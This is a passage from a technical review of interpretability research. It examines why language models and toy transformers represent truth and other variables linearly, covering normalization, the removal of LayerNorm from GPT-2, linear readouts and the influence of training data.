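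because both sides contain $a(x_1)$, $a(x_2)$, $b(y_1)$, $b(y_2)$ and $2c$. The average score for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" equals the average for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". No cutoff can put both true statements on one side and both false ones on the other.

This argument works for any matrix $W$, as long as the attention weights are fixed. The same algebra hides disc colour from linear probes in Othello-GPT. The averages over all true and all false pairs are also equal, and *LEACE* proves that a linear classifier can then do no better than a constant guess, even though the information is present.

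### How normalization turns length into direction

The subject and the attribute together contribute

$$\zeta(x,y) = \big(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\big) + \big(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\big).$$

Suppose all four coefficients are 1. If the statement is true, then $g^{-1}(y) = x$ and $g(x) = y$, so the terms of $\zeta$ cancel and its squared length is 0. If the statement is false, the four terms are orthogonal unit vectors, so the squared length is 4.

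Attention averages over two positions, so only half of $\zeta$ enters the vector. If the position terms in $W$ cancel, the vector at $y$ is $v = e_y + p_2 + \zeta/2$.

| First statement | Squared length of $\zeta$ | Squared length of $v$ | Component along $p_2$ before normalization | Component along $p_2$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| False | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |

The component along $p_2$ is always 1 before normalization, so it carries no information. Normalization divides it by the length, giving $1/\|v\|$, and a cutoff of 0.64 then separates true statements from false ones. This converts a difference in length into a difference along a fixed direction.

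Theorem 2 of the paper states the general result. Without normalization, no linear separator exists at the attribute token. With it, one exists whenever $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2 \neq 0$. If $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=\alpha$, $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$ and the position terms cancel, the theorem gives a margin (the distance from the cutoff to the nearest example) of at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 + 2(\alpha^2+\beta^2)}}\right),$$

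which is 0.149 when both coefficients are 1. The proof, however, leaves out the factor of ½ from the attention average when it computes the lengths. Including it replaces $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$ with $(\alpha^2+\beta^2)/4$ and reduces the margin to 0.065, half the gap in the table. The separator still exists.

The same cancellation happens at $x'$, where the model predicts the final attribute. With coefficients of 1 and no position terms, the correct attribute $g(x')$ scores 0.27 after a true statement, and the other attributes score 0. After a false statement, $g(x')$ and the first subject's attribute $g(x)$ both score 0.24, so the model is less confident. But this tie would occur without normalization too. A model could therefore adjust its predictions to the truth of the first statement, at least partly, without having a linear code for it.

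### How training produces the cancellation

Normalization also affects which matrix $W$ the model learns. Because the model divides by total length, it can raise the score of $g(x)$ either by adding more of $u_{g(x)}$ or by removing everything else. Once it has learned to add $u_{g(x)}$, its vector at the subject is roughly $e_x + u_{g(x)}$. Training then pushes this vector in the direction

$$u_{g(x)} - \tfrac12\big(e_x + u_{g(x)}\big) = \tfrac12\big(u_{g(x)} - e_x\big),$$

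which strengthens the correct attribute and subtracts the subject. Without normalization, nothing would push the model to subtract $e_x$, because $U$ ignores that direction. In a simplified model without position embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps are enough to produce the structure of $W$ given above, apart from small errors.

This derivation doesn't require false statements in the training data. The model with fixed attention still separated true statements from false ones when trained only on true statements ($\rho = 1$).

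The result changes if the model can learn its attention weights. When every training statement is true, the first statement only adds noise to the prediction of $y'$, so $x'$ soon attends almost entirely to itself. Information about the first statement then no longer reaches that position, and no probe could find it there. Even a few false statements prevent this. A linear code still appeared at $\rho = 0.999$, though later in training than at lower $\rho$.

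### From the toy model to pretrained language models

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention weights, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$. The model memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, but predicted them confidently even after false statements. A linear code for truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model began to lower its confidence after false statements.

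Before normalization, a linear probe on this trained model did no better than always guessing the more common answer, but it succeeded afterwards. The proof no longer guarantees the failure before normalization, because learned attention is a second nonlinearity. For instance, an attribute could attend more strongly to a subject that matches it. But the trained head took roughly the average of $x$ and $y$, much like the toy model, so the before-and-after comparison is good evidence that normalization created the linear code here.

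The evidence is weaker for ordinary transformers. Networks with 2, 5 and 9 layers trained on factual sentences also memorized first and encoded truth later. By the end of training, a linear probe on the last layer separated true from false sentences almost perfectly. But these networks had MLPs, so normalization may not have been responsible.

Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, also encodes truth linearly and uses that encoding. Linear probes scored over 95% on its middle and late layers. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less likely. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

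Both phases could be tracked through the training of Pythia-6.9B by placing four statements in a row and probing for whether the preceding context was true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the two phases overlap much more than in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization itself made truth linearly readable there, and the linear encoding emerged gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

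*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also describes a gradual change. At layer 7, the strongest truth-related direction classified affirmative statements correctly but gave reversed results for negated ones, much as disc colour reverses from turn to turn in Othello-GPT. This direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with 10% for a general direction that worked for both kinds of statement. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger. The attention and MLP layers in between could explain such a gradual change, but a single normalization step would not.

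### Could an MLP do the same work?

In the toy model with fixed attention, normalization is the only nonlinearity that acts on the sum of the subject and attribute terms. Theorem 2 therefore shows that the model needs some nonlinearity there, but not that the nonlinearity has to be normalization.

A ReLU layer would also work in place of normalization. With coefficients of 1, the components of $v$ along the subject embeddings are all 0 after a true statement. After a false one, the component for $x$ is −½ and the component for $g^{-1}(y)$ is +½. The MLP can have one ReLU neuron per subject that reads that subject's component, with all these neurons writing to the same output direction. Their total is 0 for a true statement and ½ for a false one, so a linear probe can read truth from the MLP's output.

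Conversely, normalization can replace an MLP in many other tasks. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network made only of linear layers and LayerNorm, with just three neurons per layer, can correctly classify any finite set of distinct examples, however they are labelled, if it has enough layers. Exclusive-or needs only one normalization step. For example, with Othello's ownership $s$ and turn $t$, normalizing the vector $(s+t,\,1)$ divides its constant second entry by the vector's length, as in the truth model, so that entry becomes 0.45 for a black disc and 1 for a white one.

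The proof is about what suitable weights could do, so it doesn't establish how much trained transformers, which also have attention and MLPs, rely on this ability.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that they rely on it very little. LayerNorm's only nonlinear step is dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each token's vector. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced $\sigma$ with a constant $\bar\sigma$:

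$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta.$$

Without its nonlinear scaling, LayerNorm is a linear function plus a constant, which the next layer's weights can absorb. Replacing every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small with this function at once broke the model. Replacing them one at a time while fine-tuning on about 500 million tokens worked well, giving a loss on web text of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm.

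The trained network thus depended on LayerNorm, but a little more training removed most of that dependence. One reason may be that $\sigma$ varied little between tokens, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers, so dividing by $\sigma$ was already close to dividing by a constant.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) faded out all the LayerNorms at the same time. The table compares the losses on web text after fine-tuning.

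| GPT-2 size | With LayerNorm | Removed one at a time (Baroni and colleagues) | Faded out together (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Removing normalization raises the loss only slightly at every model size. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a GPT-2-scale network with a different attention function and leaky ReLU. Removing all 25 normalization layers raised its loss by only 0.0087, although the extra fine-tuning may have hidden some of the damage.

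The main experiments in these studies measured predictions, not whether intermediate variables stayed linearly readable. Baroni and colleagues also tested two methods that treat parts of the model as linear. The first estimates how much an attention head directly changes the score of the correct token, holding $\sigma$ fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, the estimate's average error was 49% of the average true effect. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was zero because a given direction in the final vector has the same effect on the scores for every input.

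The second method estimates the effect of replacing one prompt's activations with another's at an earlier layer, assuming that the output changes in proportion to the change in activations. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate, which suggests that other nonlinearities cause most of the error. So normalization is not the main reason additive edits to early layers have complicated effects.

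Removing LayerNorm did disable one function that resembles the truth mechanism. The last MLP in GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" that raise or lower all the output scores by similar amounts. This shift alone doesn't change the probabilities, but the neurons also change the length of the final vector, which normalization converts into higher or lower confidence. Fixing three of these neurons at their average activations increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

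The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the confidence neurons only partly explains this. Still, GPT-2 did use length to carry some information. Baroni and colleagues have released GPT-2 models with and without LayerNorm, and a useful next experiment would be to train truth probes on both kinds. If the probes work equally well on both at every layer, these models do not need normalization for their linear truth code.

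### Training without normalization

All of these GPT-2 models originally learned with LayerNorm, which may have helped linear codes to form. Kanavalau and colleagues came closer to testing this by training small language models from scratch on simple stories. They replaced each normalization layer with a mixture,

$$g\,\frac{h}{r(h)}\odot\gamma + (1-g)\,c\,h\odot\tilde\gamma,$$

where $r(h)$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries, $c$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are learned scales. The gate $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls to 0, which leaves a purely linear operation. Models of 1 to 30 million parameters finished with no normalization at all and a loss only 0.8% to 1.8% higher than normal.

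The last normalization layer, just before the unembedding, was the hardest to remove. Without it, training keeps lengthening the final vector once the model is mostly right, because a longer vector raises the correct token's probability. For example, if the correct token has a score of 1 and its only competitor has 0, the correct token's probability is 73%. Doubling the vector doubles the scores and raises that probability to 88%. With final normalization, doubling the vector has no effect. To remove this layer, Kanavalau and colleagues added a penalty that kept the vector near a fixed length.

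These models still had normalization early in training. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) found that transformers trained without normalization had higher loss on two text datasets than transformers with it, wherever in the block it was placed. But we can't tell from the loss alone whether the linear codes were worse.

Another approach replaces normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) uses Dynamic Tanh,

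$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

and *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) uses $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, an S-shaped function with a learned shift $s$. The second paper reports that this function outperforms LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on tasks including image recognition and modelling DNA sequences. Both methods replace one nonlinearity with another, so their success doesn't show that a network can do without the nonlinearity.

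The replacements are also not interchangeable with normalization in the truth model. With coefficients of 1, a false statement adds pairs of entries, +½ and −½, that cancel in a true one. Tanh maps +½ and −½ to numbers that are still exactly opposite, so the result is again a sum of a subject term and an attribute term, and a linear probe still fails. A shift such as $s$ or unequal coefficients break this symmetry, so a model trained with Dynamic Tanh could find other weights that make truth readable by a linear probe.

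In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) analysed the features of a four-layer transformer after replacing its LayerNorms with Dynamic Tanh. They trained sparse autoencoders that could reuse directions from earlier layers. At each layer, about 55% to 75% of the active features came from earlier layers' sets. This is compatible with directions persisting through the residual stream without LayerNorm, but they did not run a matching analysis on the model with LayerNorm.

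### Before or after the residual addition

The original transformer normalized the sum of a layer's input and output, an arrangement called Post-LN. Most recent language models use Pre-LN, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that the layer reads:

$$\text{Post-LN: } x_{l+1} = N\big(x_l + f_l(x_l)\big), \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l\big(N(x_l)\big).$$

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains that Pre-LN is appealing because its gradients are better behaved at the start of training and it can train without learning-rate warmup. Pre-LN also keeps the residual stream a plain sum. Post-LN instead transforms everything accumulated so far at every layer, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes.

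If we ignore the learned scales and the mean subtraction, Post-LN preserves the directions in the stream but shrinks the vectors that earlier layers added. Suppose each layer adds a vector that is orthogonal to the stream and has the same length. Normalization then divides both the stream and the new vector by $\sqrt2$. After 24 such additions, the starting vector has a weight of $1/4096$, compared with 1 in Pre-LN. Post-LN therefore acts much like the decaying skip connections described earlier, except that the rate of decay depends on the input.

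The placement of normalization also determines where a probe can detect the truth code. Ravfogel and colleagues' trained one-layer model used Post-LN, which writes the normalized vector back to the stream, so a probe on the stream can read truth immediately. In a Pre-LN network, the same step would make truth readable only in the input to the next attention or MLP layer, and a probe on the stream could not detect it until a later layer wrote it there.

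Most of the length information in a Pre-LN residual stream never reaches the next layer's computation. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that many features in ordinary sparse autoencoders detect length instead of content, because these autoencoders select features by dot products, which grow with the length of the activation vector. Scoring by cosine similarity recovered features that the standard method never learned. However, length did carry useful information in deep LayerNorm layers and for sentiment.

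Placement also affects how much representations change between layers. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared two 130-million-parameter language models that differed only in placement. With Pre-LN, the deeper layers had increasingly similar activations, and removing most layers after the first did little damage. With Post-LN, the most similar layers were near the start. A probe should therefore transfer more easily between deep layers in the Pre-LN model, but this may be partly because those layers compute very little. A likely cause, described in *Peri-LN* (2025), is that the Pre-LN residual stream can grow exponentially with depth, so a fixed-size addition changes its direction less and less.

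The most direct comparison of normalization placements using probes comes from translation. *Exploring the Impact of Layer Normalization for Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (2023) trained classifiers at each layer to recognize the source or target language from individual tokens. The Pre-LN models were more sensitive than the Post-LN models to how the input marked the desired language, and they were worse at translating between language pairs absent from training. Placement therefore affected how the models handled language information. The comparison does not show whether placement matters for a variable that the network must compute itself, because language is marked in the input and evident in the output.

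## Does a linear output layer force linear representation?

Another explanation for linear codes is that the parts of a network that read a variable may favor them, regardless of which parts wrote it. A language model computes its predictions with a single matrix multiplication at the end, so everything that affects them must reach that step in a form that a matrix can extract. Attention and MLP layers also begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so training might favor linear codes for intermediate variables throughout the network for a similar reason.

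### What the output formula guarantees

With a linear readout followed by a softmax, the log-odds between two words equal the dot product of the final vector $\lambda(x)$ and the difference between the words' unembedding vectors, $\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)$. This holds however the network computed $\lambda(x)$. But a concept such as gender has a single direction only if these differences are parallel for all pairs of words that differ in gender. Park and colleagues assume this in their theorems and don't explain why it would be true.

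*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Yibo Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain it with a very simple model. (This Jiang is not one of those mentioned earlier.) Each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The model has no layers. It learns a vector $f(d)$ for each kind of context $d$ and a vector $g(c)$ for each word $c$, and it predicts words with a softmax over $f(d)^\top g(c)$.

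Write $\Delta_c$ for the difference between the vectors of two words that differ only in one concept. Suppose that in every context that leaves this concept open, the odds are the same for every such pair. Then $f(d)^\top\Delta_c$ is the same constant for every pair, and for any two pairs

$$f(d)^\top(\Delta_c - \Delta_{c'}) = 0.$$

$\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_{c'}$ can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all these context vectors, so their projections onto the span of those vectors are equal.

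The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption for real language. The result is also trivial in the important case where both values of the concept are equally likely, because the constant is then zero, and so is the part of $\Delta_c$ that the theorem covers.

### How gradient descent aligns the differences

Jiang and colleagues' second argument doesn't need equal odds. It uses contexts that fix the concept, so that words with the wrong value have a probability of zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the gap between the scores. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the vectors for contexts that fix the concept at 1 and at 0. This part of the training problem has the simplified loss

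$$L = \sum_c \Big[\exp(-f_1^\top\Delta_c) + \exp(f_0^\top\Delta_c)\Big].$$

Each pair of words has its own $\Delta_c$, but all pairs share the same $f_1$ and $f_0$. If these two vectors stay fixed, gradient descent turns every $\Delta_c$ towards the direction that separates $f_1$ from $f_0$ by the widest margin, so all the differences end up parallel.

For example, let $f_1 = (1,0)$ and $f_0 = (-1,0)$. Suppose the difference for "king" and "queen" starts at $(0,1)$ and the one for "man" and "woman" at $(0,-1)$, so they point in opposite directions. The loss depends only on the first coordinate, so training increases that coordinate and doesn't change the second. When the differences reach $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$, their cosine similarity is 0.92. At $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ it is 0.98, but reaching that point takes about 150 times as long, because the gradient shrinks exponentially.

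If training also updates the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, $f_1 - f_0$ becomes parallel to the word differences too. The same direction then works for both reading the concept and changing it.

These proofs cover one concept and one part of the loss, but simulations with the full loss gave similar results. With three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.97 among word differences, among context differences, and between word and context differences. In the language model LLaMA-2, the difference between the French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with related word differences than with unrelated ones. The alignment was weaker than in the simulations.

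Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". Their model partly supports this, since it has no residual connections, attention, MLPs or normalization. But it has a linear readout, which both arguments depend on. The concepts in the model are also not intermediate variables, because they are properties of the word the model has to predict.

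### Why the guarantee stops at the last layer

Let $h$ be the activations at some earlier layer, and let $F$ be everything the network does between there and the output layer, so that $\lambda(x) = F(h)$. Then

$$\log\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)} = F(h)^\top\big(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)\big).$$

The log-odds are linear in $F(h)$, but $F$ contains attention, MLPs and normalization, so they need not be linear in $h$.

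If we replace $h$ with $R(h)$ and change $F$ to undo $R$, every prediction stays the same, even if $R$ turns a linear code into a highly nonlinear one. The predictions constrain the final vector much more. If two networks make the same predictions, their log-odds agree for every pair of words. As long as the differences between unembedding vectors span the whole space in both networks, a matrix converts one network's final vectors into the other's, so a variable that is linear in one is linear in the other.

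Even in the last layer, the formula applies only to what affects the next word. In Othello-GPT, each move's score must be a linear function of the final vector, so legality must be close to linear there. The formula doesn't require ownership of the squares to be linear, even though the network uses ownership to work out legality. The onion code in recurrent networks is an extreme case, because in the toy model the only symbol a linear probe can always read is the one the network is about to output.

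The formula also guarantees less about steering than about reading. If $\beta$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, adding $t\beta$ to $\lambda$ multiplies each word's unnormalized probability by $\exp(t\beta^\top\gamma(y))$. An unrelated word therefore gains if its vector has a large component along $\beta$. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) saw this when they tried to change "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates" in the language model Gemma-3-4B. As they added the probe's weights, much of the probability first moved to words such as "to".

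Their alternative adds $\beta$ to the average unembedding vector that the model predicts, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma\mid\lambda]$, and then finds the $\lambda$ that produces the new average. They prove that any $\lambda$ that gives the probe the desired value with the least change in the predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, has this form. The resulting change in $\lambda$ generally differs between contexts, so a concept can be read along a fixed direction even when the edit that changes the predictions least has no fixed direction.

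If the output layer were the main source of linear codes, they should be clearest just before it. The studies that Lee and colleagues survey mostly found the opposite. Probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and then declined. For a group of variables that included truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, the best layer was the 15th of 28. Researchers found nonlinear codes most often in the last layers. This may be because late layers discard variables that no longer matter for the next word, but that doesn't explain the linear codes in the middle layers.

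### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, propose a guarantee that would extend to earlier layers. It concerns what they call linear interfaces, which include the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and the product $W_O W_V$ that an attention head uses to copy information. Their theorem assumes a transformer in which

- each layer adds its output to a residual stream,
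- $W_O W_V$ and $W_U$ act on the stream as linear maps,
- every position uses the same weights, and
- the unembedding computes the output scores linearly.

Let $h(c)$ be the activation vector in context $c$, and let $W$ be the matrix of a linear interface. A feature $f$ is "communicable" if at least two contexts share a value of it, and if some fixed vector $\phi$ and some function $g$ satisfy

$$\phi^\top W h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad\text{for every context } c.$$

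According to the theorem, all the information about a communicable feature then lies in a single subspace, which is the same for every context. The proof has four steps:

1. Let $w = W^\top\phi$. Then $w^\top h(c) = g(f(c))$.
2. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, their activations have the same dot product with $w$, so they can differ only at right angles to it.
3. Split each activation vector into $h_f(c) + \eta(c)$, where $\eta(c)$ is at right angles to $w$ and $h_f(c)$ carries the feature.
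4. The subspace is the span of all the vectors $h_f(c)$.

The main problem is in the first step, where $w$ is already the weight vector of a linear probe that recovers $g(f(c))$ without error. The definition of "communicable" requires such a probe to exist, and the rest of the proof only names its direction.

The third step also needs repair, because Saurez and colleagues treat the split as unique and it isn't. With $w = (1,0)$, the vector $(2,5)$ could be split into $(2,0)+(0,5)$ or $(2,3)+(0,2)$. If the choice varies between contexts, the resulting subspace could be the whole space. Defining $h_f(c)$ as the component along $w$ fixes this and makes the subspace the line through $w$.

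The definition is also too broad, because $g$ can assign the same number to different values of the feature. If $\phi$ and $g$ are both zero, the equation holds for every feature, so disc colour in Othello-GPT would count as communicable even though a linear probe can't read it. Requiring $g$ to distinguish the values would exclude such cases. But the theorem would then apply only to variables we already know to be linearly readable, so we couldn't use it to find out whether an intermediate variable is.

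The proof needs only a vector and a matrix that acts on it. It doesn't use the assumption of an additive residual stream, so it would work equally well for the state of a recurrent network or for a transformer without skip connections. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that linear representation depends on the residual stream.

### Reading directions and feature directions

The subspace in the theorem need not contain the direction along which the feature changes the activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the two can be almost perpendicular. Their construction works like this. Suppose a text about a cat adds $a_{\text{cat}}$ to the activations and a happy text adds $a_{\text{happy}}$, and two probes have weights $b_{\text{cat}}$ and $b_{\text{happy}}$:

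$$a_{\text{cat}} = (1,0,3,0), \qquad b_{\text{cat}} = (1,0,0,3),$$

$$a_{\text{happy}} = (0,1,3,0), \qquad b_{\text{happy}} = (0,1,0,3).$$

Each probe gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. The cosine similarity between $a_{\text{cat}}$ and $b_{\text{cat}}$ is only 0.1, while the two features' own vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Adding $b_{\text{cat}}$ to the activations would raise the "cat" reading by 10 and the "happy" reading by 9. Linear reading requires each probe to give 0 on the other features' vectors, but it places few other limits on the geometry unless the vectors have to be short.

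Saurez and colleagues also claim that a token such as "France" provides the direction for the concept of France wherever it occurs. Their proof assumes that the token's activation vector contains little else. To test the claim, they classified descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" by comparing the descriptions' activations with those of the class names. The best attention head in LLaMA3-8B was right 84% of the time for six classes of animal and 52% for six emotions, where guessing gives 17%. In GPT-2 Small, the figures were 25% and 17%, even though the model identified the emotion 50% of the time when they scored the class names as continuations of a prompt.

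The larger model clearly has some shared directions. But GPT-2 Small has the same linear interfaces, so these interfaces don't guarantee that a class's name provides a usable direction for the class. All four models in the study have linear output layers, so the classification results can't show whether those layers produce the shared directions.

### Replacing the output layer with an MLP

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, using an MLP as its output layer instead of the usual linear unembedding. They trained a separate linear probe on the MLP's input vectors, and blocked the probe's gradients so that it couldn't influence the transformer.

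The network reached about 95% validation accuracy, but the linear probe reached only about 20%. The network's number embeddings showed no circular Fourier structure. With some other random seeds, Fourier structure did appear and the linear probe succeeded. A linear probe can read the answer from sines and cosines of the answer's angle for the same reason that a linear classifier can identify every month on a circle.

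Saurez and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear output layer permits linear codes but doesn't require them. The successful runs are good evidence that it permits them, because a linear code formed without a linear layer immediately after it. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds, so it's unclear how often this happens. It also doesn't report the size of the MLP or include a matching run with a linear output layer.

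The failed probes are harder to interpret, because their low accuracy may reflect an unfinished computation rather than a nonlinear code for a finished answer. An MLP ends with a matrix multiplication, so this network still has a linear readout, only one layer later. The answer must therefore be linearly readable from the MLP's hidden layer with about 95% accuracy. The probe was applied one layer earlier, where the network may not have finished the division. Guessing would give about 1% accuracy, so the probe's 20% suggests that the network had done part of the division by that point.

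A matching run with a linear output layer would not settle this. If that network reached 95% accuracy, a linear probe on its final vector could do at least as well, because the output layer is itself a linear probe. The probed variable would also be the network's output rather than an intermediate variable. A better test would probe for an intermediate variable at the same early layer in networks with linear and MLP outputs, over many seeds. The earlier network that learned modular multiplication without attention or skip connections can't provide this comparison either, because it kept its linear unembedding.

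The paper presents the experiment as a test against Jiang and colleagues' account, in which linear structure comes from training. But that account also relies on a linear readout followed by a softmax, so it doesn't apply to a network with an MLP output. The two explanations are compatible, because the readout determines which arrangements of the final vectors give good predictions, and gradient descent determines which of those arrangements the network learns.

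### How the pressure could reach earlier layers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes an argument that applies to every layer. It argues that linear codes are the "natural format" for a network's information because most of the network's computation consists of linear operations. A neuron in the next layer can easily respond to a variable represented along a direction, as Nanda and colleagues also suggested, whereas the network may need extra steps to read a nonlinear code. The paper acknowledges that networks can use nonlinear codes and describes the inefficiency of such codes as an intuition.

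For an MLP, the extra cost can be small. Suppose a neuron should fire when one Othello disc is black ($c = 1$) and another square is empty ($e = 1$, otherwise 0). If colour has its own direction, one neuron is enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c + 2e - 2).$$

If the activations carry only ownership $s$ and turn $t$, two neurons produce the same result:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t+2e-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t+2e-3).$$

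Both versions equal 1 when the disc is black and the square is empty, and 0 otherwise. The nonlinear code needs one more neuron but no extra layer, because the MLP's second matrix can add the two terms.

Hewitt points out in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that starting with a linear map doesn't make a function linear. In Othello-GPT, the first matrix of each MLP turns 512 numbers into 2,048, so it can preserve all the information in the activations, however they encode it. The neurons can then decode it in combination. The unembedding is different because only a softmax follows it, and a softmax doesn't combine scores in a way that could decode a variable.

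Attention's value and output matrices don't require a linear code for copying either. A head that attends to one position can copy a circle or an onion code as easily as a direction. But averaging over several positions can erase a variable that isn't linearly encoded. Suppose one position holds $(s,t) = (1,1)$ and another holds $(-1,-1)$, so both encode "black". Their average is $(0,0)$. Two positions that encode "white", $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, also average to $(0,0)$, so a head that attends equally to both positions gives the same output for either colour. If colour had its own direction, the averages would be $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Attention therefore favours a linear code when later layers need an average or a count over many positions.

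The choice of where to attend has a linear step of its own. Park and colleagues' work on softmax geometry points out that attention uses the same kind of formula as the output layer. The log-ratio of the weights on positions $s$ and $s'$ is, up to a constant scale,

$$\log\frac{a_{t,s}}{a_{t,s'}} = q_t^\top(k_s - k_{s'}),$$

which is linear in the query $q_t$. But the keys also depend on the input, so a query and a key can multiply two variables together. As shown earlier, a single head can compute disc colour this way from activations in which no linear probe could read it. Saurez and colleagues likewise acknowledge that features that work through queries and keys may fall outside their theorem.

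In a network with skip connections, the unembedding acts directly on every block's output, apart from the shared normalization. Training can therefore reward an early block for writing output that the unembedding can use without further processing. This might encourage linear codes for variables that directly favour certain outputs, but it gives no reason to expect one for a variable such as ownership, which later blocks must combine with other variables before it can affect the output.

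A better explanation for why ownership is represented linearly may be that many later neurons use it. With a nonlinear code, each of them needs its own decoding step, as in the two-neuron example. It can take less computation for one MLP to decode the variable once and write the result along a direction that all later layers can read. Lee and colleagues mention a similar idea, that networks tend to use information that takes little computation to retrieve, but call it largely speculative.

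Linear codes also have a cost of their own, because they take up more room. Garg and colleagues consider a layer that stores $m$ features as a sum of vectors, with at most $k$ of them active at once. If later layers can use any decoding method, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. If they must read each feature with a linear probe, the layer needs at least on the order of

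$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of active features doubles the required width in the first case and quadruples it in the second. Giving each probe a bias and an activation function, which makes it equivalent to a single neuron, hardly helps. A network that decodes features with many neurons together could therefore fit more of them into the same width than a network whose neurons each read a feature on their own.

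## How much depends on the data, the task and the size of the network?

Two networks with different components often also differ in depth, starting weights or training data. Any of these differences can change how consistently a network represents a variable, so researchers may wrongly credit a component with the effect. The effect of the data is clearest in a two-layer linear network, which has no residual connections, attention, activation functions or normalization. Yang and colleagues solve the training of such a network in the paper that proves the attenuation law. The network still develops parallel concept directions, and the data determine how parallel they finally become.

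### Signal and noise in a linear network

The network turns an input $x$ into a hidden vector $z = Wx$ and then into a prediction $W_r z$. It has only one of the parts this report considers, the linear readout. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large readout weights.

Take the coloured shapes from the abstraction-score example again, with $s = \pm 1$ for squares and circles and $c = \pm 1$ for red and blue. The average input for each combination always has the form

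$$x(s,c) = x_0 + s\,x_S + c\,x_C + sc\,x_{SC}.$$

The difference between squares and circles is $2(x_S + x_{SC})$ for red shapes and $2(x_S - x_{SC})$ for blue ones. The part $x_S$ is the same for both colours, so Yang and colleagues call it the signal. They call $x_{SC}$ the noise because it makes the two differences point in different directions, although it isn't random. The inverse signal-to-noise ratio is

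$$\nu = \frac{\|x_{SC}\|^2}{\|x_S\|^2},$$

and if the parts are at right angles to each other, the abstraction score for shape is

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

In the earlier example with a score of 0.8, the signal had length 3 and the noise had length 1, so $\nu = 1/9$.

The targets have a ratio of their own. If $\nu_x$ is the ratio for the inputs and $\nu_y$ the ratio for the targets, the hidden layer's score after unlimited training is

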